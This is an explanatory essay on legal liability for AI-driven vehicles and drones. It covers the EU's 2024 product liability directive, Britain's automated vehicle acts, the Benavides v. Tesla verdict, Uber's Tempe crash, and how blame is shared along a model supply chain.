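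Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is easiest when one item differs from its design, such as a car with a cracked brake disc. But every car in a fleet can have the same model weights, so the victim usually has to argue that the design itself is unsafe, and the result then depends on what the court compares the design with. Suppose a fleet injures 80% fewer people than human drivers do, but its cars occasionally pull away while somebody is still on a crossing. The car is safer than most people would expect if the court considers its whole record, but worse than an ordinary driver if the court considers only that situation. The second comparison is fairer to the victim, who gains nothing from the injuries the fleet prevented elsewhere, but it would make almost every unusual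 error a defect.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person or company intended harm, knowingly took a serious risk or was grossly careless. This is hard in a large company, where one engineer may know about a fault and another may approve the release. Concealment can be easier to prove. Cruise, for example, was criminally fined for a false report, rather than for dragging the pedestrian.

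### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software as well as physical goods. A digital service counts as a component if a product needs it for one of its functions, so the directive covers a drone's language model even if the model runs in a data centre. A company that builds a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi company can't avoid liability by keeping its cars instead of selling them.

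Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, mainly death, injury and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. A family can claim if the drone falls on their car, but a plumber needs another legal basis to claim for damage to a van used only for work.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product can keep learning after sale and whether it has been recalled. A recall like those for Waymo's cars could therefore help a claimant. The release of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

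Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present that evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This matters for a learned model because a pedestrian could do nothing with a file of billions of weights, but might find a replay of the decision and the test results for similar crossings very useful.

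The court has to presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

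The directive doesn't define "likely", and how much the last presumption helps a victim depends on the country's standard of proof. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% probable that a defect in the model caused a crash. In Ireland, where civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, the victim would win without the presumption. German courts normally require something much closer to certainty, so the presumption could decide the case there.

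A company can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible for anyone to discover. This defence doesn't help a developer that simply tested too little. The developer of a vision-language-action model (VLA) might still argue that, among countless possible scenes, nobody could have found the one combination of glare and a pushchair that made the model fail. Member states may remove the defence for certain products.

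### Liability after an update

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. If the integrator retrains its VLA to avoid floods and the new version is worse at crossings, the integrator is liable for injuries at crossings even though the original car was safe there. It may also be liable for a flood injury if it took too long to release a necessary update.

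Victims have three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear. The ten years start again after a substantial modification. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee and also creates or increases a hazard. Some retraining could meet that test, so a company should keep a risk assessment for every version.

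The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. It is less clear which rules cover a car that reached the market in November 2026 and receives a new driving model in 2027. A victim could argue that the new model is itself a product and so comes under the new rules.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of the year, but in June Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were not progressing. Delay matters to victims because they generally can't rely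 on a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, but they can't create a disclosure procedure that national law excludes.

The directive also doesn't help a pedestrian who blames the operator for careless use, such as sending the robotaxi out in snow when its manufacturer had approved it for rain but not snow. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The proposal was abandoned in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). These claims therefore still depend on national law, which in some countries makes a vehicle's keeper liable regardless of fault.

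### Great Britain's insurers pay first

British law separates paying the victim from working out who was responsible. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Mondaq reports that this arrangement will continue under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. An injured cyclist would still have to show that the car caused the accident but would not have to find a defect in its AI model.

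The 2024 Act also protects the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person is not responsible for how the car drives. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer, is responsible instead. This immunity ends when the transition period after a request to take over runs out. It also doesn't cover tampering with the system or offences unrelated to driving, such as parking violations.

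A request to take over must be noticeable and give the person enough time to prepare. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second gives ten seconds' notice, it must drive itself safely for another 300 metres. It must also handle the situation safely if the person doesn't respond. A company therefore can't transfer responsibility to the person by sounding an alarm half a second before a crash.

The robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator would have to oversee its journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Companies and the people they nominate can commit an offence by giving false safety information. But many of these provisions are not yet in force, and the arrangement has not really been tested.

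The insurer also takes on the hardest part of the case, which is recovering the money from the manufacturer. It may have to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which came from the old EU directive and doesn't clearly cover standalone software. If recovery often fails, insurers will have to raise premiums, and fleet operators will pay for defects they didn't cause.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a dark rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

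McGee contributed a lot to the danger. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-an-hour limit, and he told police he had not been looking. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet. It did not sound an alert or engage its emergency brakes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

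The plaintiffs argued that Tesla was partly at fault because it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own manual said were unsuitable, and had done too little to keep them attentive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that ignoring the car's warnings led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the fatal trip.

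Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The judge let the claim go to trial because an injury can have several legal causes, and a jury could find that both McGee and Autopilot's design contributed substantially to this one. Proving a design defect requires expert testimony, and one of the plaintiffs' experts was Missy Cummings, who has also called for a ban on generative AI in weapons.

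In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Total compensation was $129 million, so Tesla owed

$$0.33 \times 129 = 42.57 \text{ million dollars},$$

plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reports. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled separately.

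In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court there was enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the award (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

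The appeal is partly about how to calculate the limit on punitive damages. Florida generally sets it at three times compensation, and the judge used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that only Tesla's share of the compensation counts. That would lower the limit to $127.71 million and the total award to about $170 million.

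The Chamber also argues that the verdict punishes innovation. It says that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had sold the car without driver assistance, and that nobody in 2019 expected a car to restrict where drivers could use such a system, watch them with a camera or brake for hazards outside its lane. The point about braking is fair, since a car that brakes for everything beside the road would cause other crashes. The points about location limits and cameras are weaker, because General Motors had sold a system with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. Tesla's manual already told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, so a victim can reasonably ask why the software didn't enforce that limit.

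The plaintiffs in the Autopilot case won without identifying the weights that caused the crash. They focused on where the system could operate and how it monitored people, and a plaintiff could ask the same questions about a VLA. The comparison is limited because Autopilot in 2019 was not a generative controller, and a robotaxi has no driver to take two-thirds of the responsibility, as McGee did. In a similar EU case under the new directive, the driver's fault would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the victims. Tesla could have had to pay the full compensation and then try to recover McGee's share from him, although the directive provides no punitive damages.

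### Standards and traffic tickets in the United States

Following common practice doesn't always protect an American company from a negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat had breached its duty of care because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

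$$B < P\,L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a separate lidar monitor costs $300 per robotaxi a year and prevents one $5 million injury in every 10,000 car-years. The average saving is $500, so leaving out the monitor would be negligent even if no competitor had one. Courts seldom decide a case by the formula alone, and the parties would disagree about $P$.

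Voluntary standards can supply the evidence for such an argument. Kierans and colleagues argue that these standards already carry legal force because courts may use them to decide what a reasonable developer would do. If an integrator ignores UL 4600 or the ASTM standard on runtime monitors, a victim's lawyer can ask why. An integrator that follows them has a better defence, but may not be protected if the harm comes from a hazard they do not cover, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse. Compliance can matter more for punitive damages. The Chamber cites a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages against Tesla, partly because Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards.

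Traffic law had a simpler gap. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues list mandatory responses to such notices among the rules the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April, and warn that the rules face political opposition and possible lawsuits.

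A notice creates an official record, even though it isn't a fine. If a fleet receives 40 notices for the same manoeuvre and its operator changes nothing, a later victim will find it much easier to show that the operator knew about the danger. The department can also use these repeated notices when it reviews a permit.

### Drone operators and their insurance

Aviation law often puts liability on the operator, because people on the ground can do little to protect themselves from a falling aircraft. In Germany, the keeper of a drone must pay for injuries on the ground without proof of fault. For small aircraft, this liability is capped at 750,000 special drawing rights (an international accounting unit), or about $1 million. EU law requires commercial operators to carry insurance for at least that amount. Someone with a lifelong brain injury may need more, and could seek the rest through a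 negligence or product liability claim.

In the United States, Part 107 requires no insurance. Victims mostly have to prove negligence, although a few states make aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground.

A new drone operator is hard to insure because its own record contains so little information. An operator with 200 deliveries a day makes 73,000 a year. If it finishes its first year without an injury, the $3/n$ rule still allows a rate of

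$$\frac{3}{73{,}000} \approx 41 \text{ per million deliveries},$$

or three injuries a year. At €500,000 per injury, the expected cost could be anywhere between almost nothing and €1.5 million a year. The insurer therefore has to look at component tests and other operators' records as well. It could also require notice before the operator replaces the language model.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

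Compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. A learning machine may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. Holding either responsible would then be unjust, and the machine can't bear responsibility.

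One reply is that strict liability can compensate the victim without blaming anybody. But John Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people also want to punish somebody for a serious wrong, and may find no suitable person. Another reply is that developers can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular error. A company that knows its model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and releases it anyway has made a choice that others can judge. This reply is convincing when the error rate was known or the testing was careless, but weaker when good tests missed a rare failure. In that case, compensation without blame may be the right result.

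The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, people blame somebody who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, tests both ideas. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 19 metres a second, it was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in well under half that distance. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object,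 and lost track of her path each time. Its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software recognised the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision among the contributing factors.

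Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

Matthias's responsibility gap barely applies here, because people chose the one-second delay, the single driver and the pedestrian rules. The difficulty was in tying those decisions to individuals clearly enough to support a criminal charge. Elish's moral crumple zone fits much better, since the only person convicted was the one in the car. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the board concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. A fair account would blame both her and the managers who relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

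If a VLA had caused the same crash, investigators might have found that it handled pedestrians away from crossings badly, without finding a rule that left them out. They could still have asked whether the developer had tested such scenes and who had approved the release given the results. A real gap in accountability would remain only if the developer had tested thoroughly and still not foreseen the failure.

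Before blaming a supervisor, a court or company should check whether the supervisor had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. The remote assistant in the Austin school-bus incident had the authority, but may have lacked the time or the information. The drone's dispatcher has minutes for each route, but an employer who sets a quota of 200 routes a day takes away much of that time.

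### Liability in the model's supply chain

Suppose an integrator buys a general-purpose language model, fine-tunes it to plan drone routes and sells the finished drone. Under the European Union's directive, the integrator is liable for the whole drone, including any defective component it built in. The model's supplier is also liable if a defect in the model made the drone defective. In that case, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover part of it from the other.

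Fine-tuning complicates the second claim, because it can weaken a model's safety behaviour. If the original model refused to route drones over crowds and the fine-tuned one doesn't, the supplier can argue that the defect didn't exist when it delivered the model. It can also argue that the defect came from the drone's design or the integrator's instructions. To settle whether the model was defective at delivery, the parties need results from the same tests before and after fine-tuning. An integrator that keeps no copy of the original model may be unable to show that the defect was already there.

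Many suppliers' terms forbid or discourage safety-critical use, and some limit what the supplier owes. These terms can't remove the rights of someone the drone injures, because the directive bars companies from limiting liability to victims by contract. They may still matter indirectly, because a court deciding whether the model was defective considers how the supplier presented it and which uses were foreseeable. A clear warning against flight control would help the supplier, but much less if its sales staff had advertised the model to drone companies.

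How the two companies split the loss can depend on their contract. If an injury costs €2 million and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of €60,000, the integrator may have to bear €1.94 million even if the model caused the whole accident. The directive also lets an integrator agree in advance not to recover anything from a small software supplier. This protects the supplier, but the integrator then has to test the supplier's models as carefully as its own.

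Free models pose a similar problem. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. An integrator that builds a hobbyist's model of this kind into a drone remains liable for the drone, but the hobbyist is not liable under the directive. The exclusion may not cover a model that a company gives away as part of its business.

The British paper of October 2026 warned that approving a driving system separately from the car could also make legal responsibility unclear. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper proposes sharing safety-management requirements and testing the system in actual vehicles. Suppose an authority approves a system on the assumption that the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds, but a carmaker installs it in a car whose brakes take 0.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels another 4 metres before it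 starts to slow down. The supplier would blame the car, and the carmaker would cite the approval. The approval should therefore state every assumption about the brakes, sensors and computer, and name the company that has to check each one. The approval would not by itself protect either company from a product claim.

### One failure of each machine

Suppose the delivery drone's language model confuses two addresses in a German town. The dispatcher approves the route, and the drone flies to the wrong garden. The drone's camera network fails to detect a man under an umbrella, and the parcel breaks his collarbone. He claims compensation from the operator, which is liable as the drone's keeper, and its insurer pays without waiting to learn which component failed.

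The insurer then tries to recover the money. The language model's mistake sent the drone to the wrong garden, but lowering a parcel onto somebody would have been just as dangerous at the right address. The camera network was supposed to prevent the injury, so the main claim should be against the integrator that built it into the drone. If the integrator bought the network and the supplier had never tested it with umbrellas, the supplier should probably bear much of the cost. The dispatcher should bear none of it, because the route map could not have shown a man standing in the garden.

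The robotaxi fails at the crossing, where the VLA pulls away in low sun while a person with a pushchair is still in front of the car. The pedestrian's legal position depends on where this happens.

| Place | Who is likely to pay first | What the pedestrian has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The insurer of the car's keeper | That the car injured her while in operation |
| Great Britain, once the 2024 Act is in operation | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |
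| Florida | The company she sues, or its insurer | Negligence or a defect, and that it caused the injury |

In Germany she could also sue the integrator under the new product rules, once they become national law. Driving at somebody on a crossing in ordinary daylight looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court should presume a defect. Her injuries are typical of that defect. In Florida she would need an expert, who might argue that a monitor with its own lidar was a reasonable alternative design.

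The integrator should bear most of the final cost, because it chose the sensors, decided whether to fit an independent monitor and released the version that failed. The VLA's supplier should contribute if it knew that the model had trouble with low sun and didn't disclose it. If it did warn the integrator, which launched anyway, the supplier's share should be small. The passenger who said "we're late, please hurry" should pay nothing, since deleting those words from the replay hardly changed what the car did.
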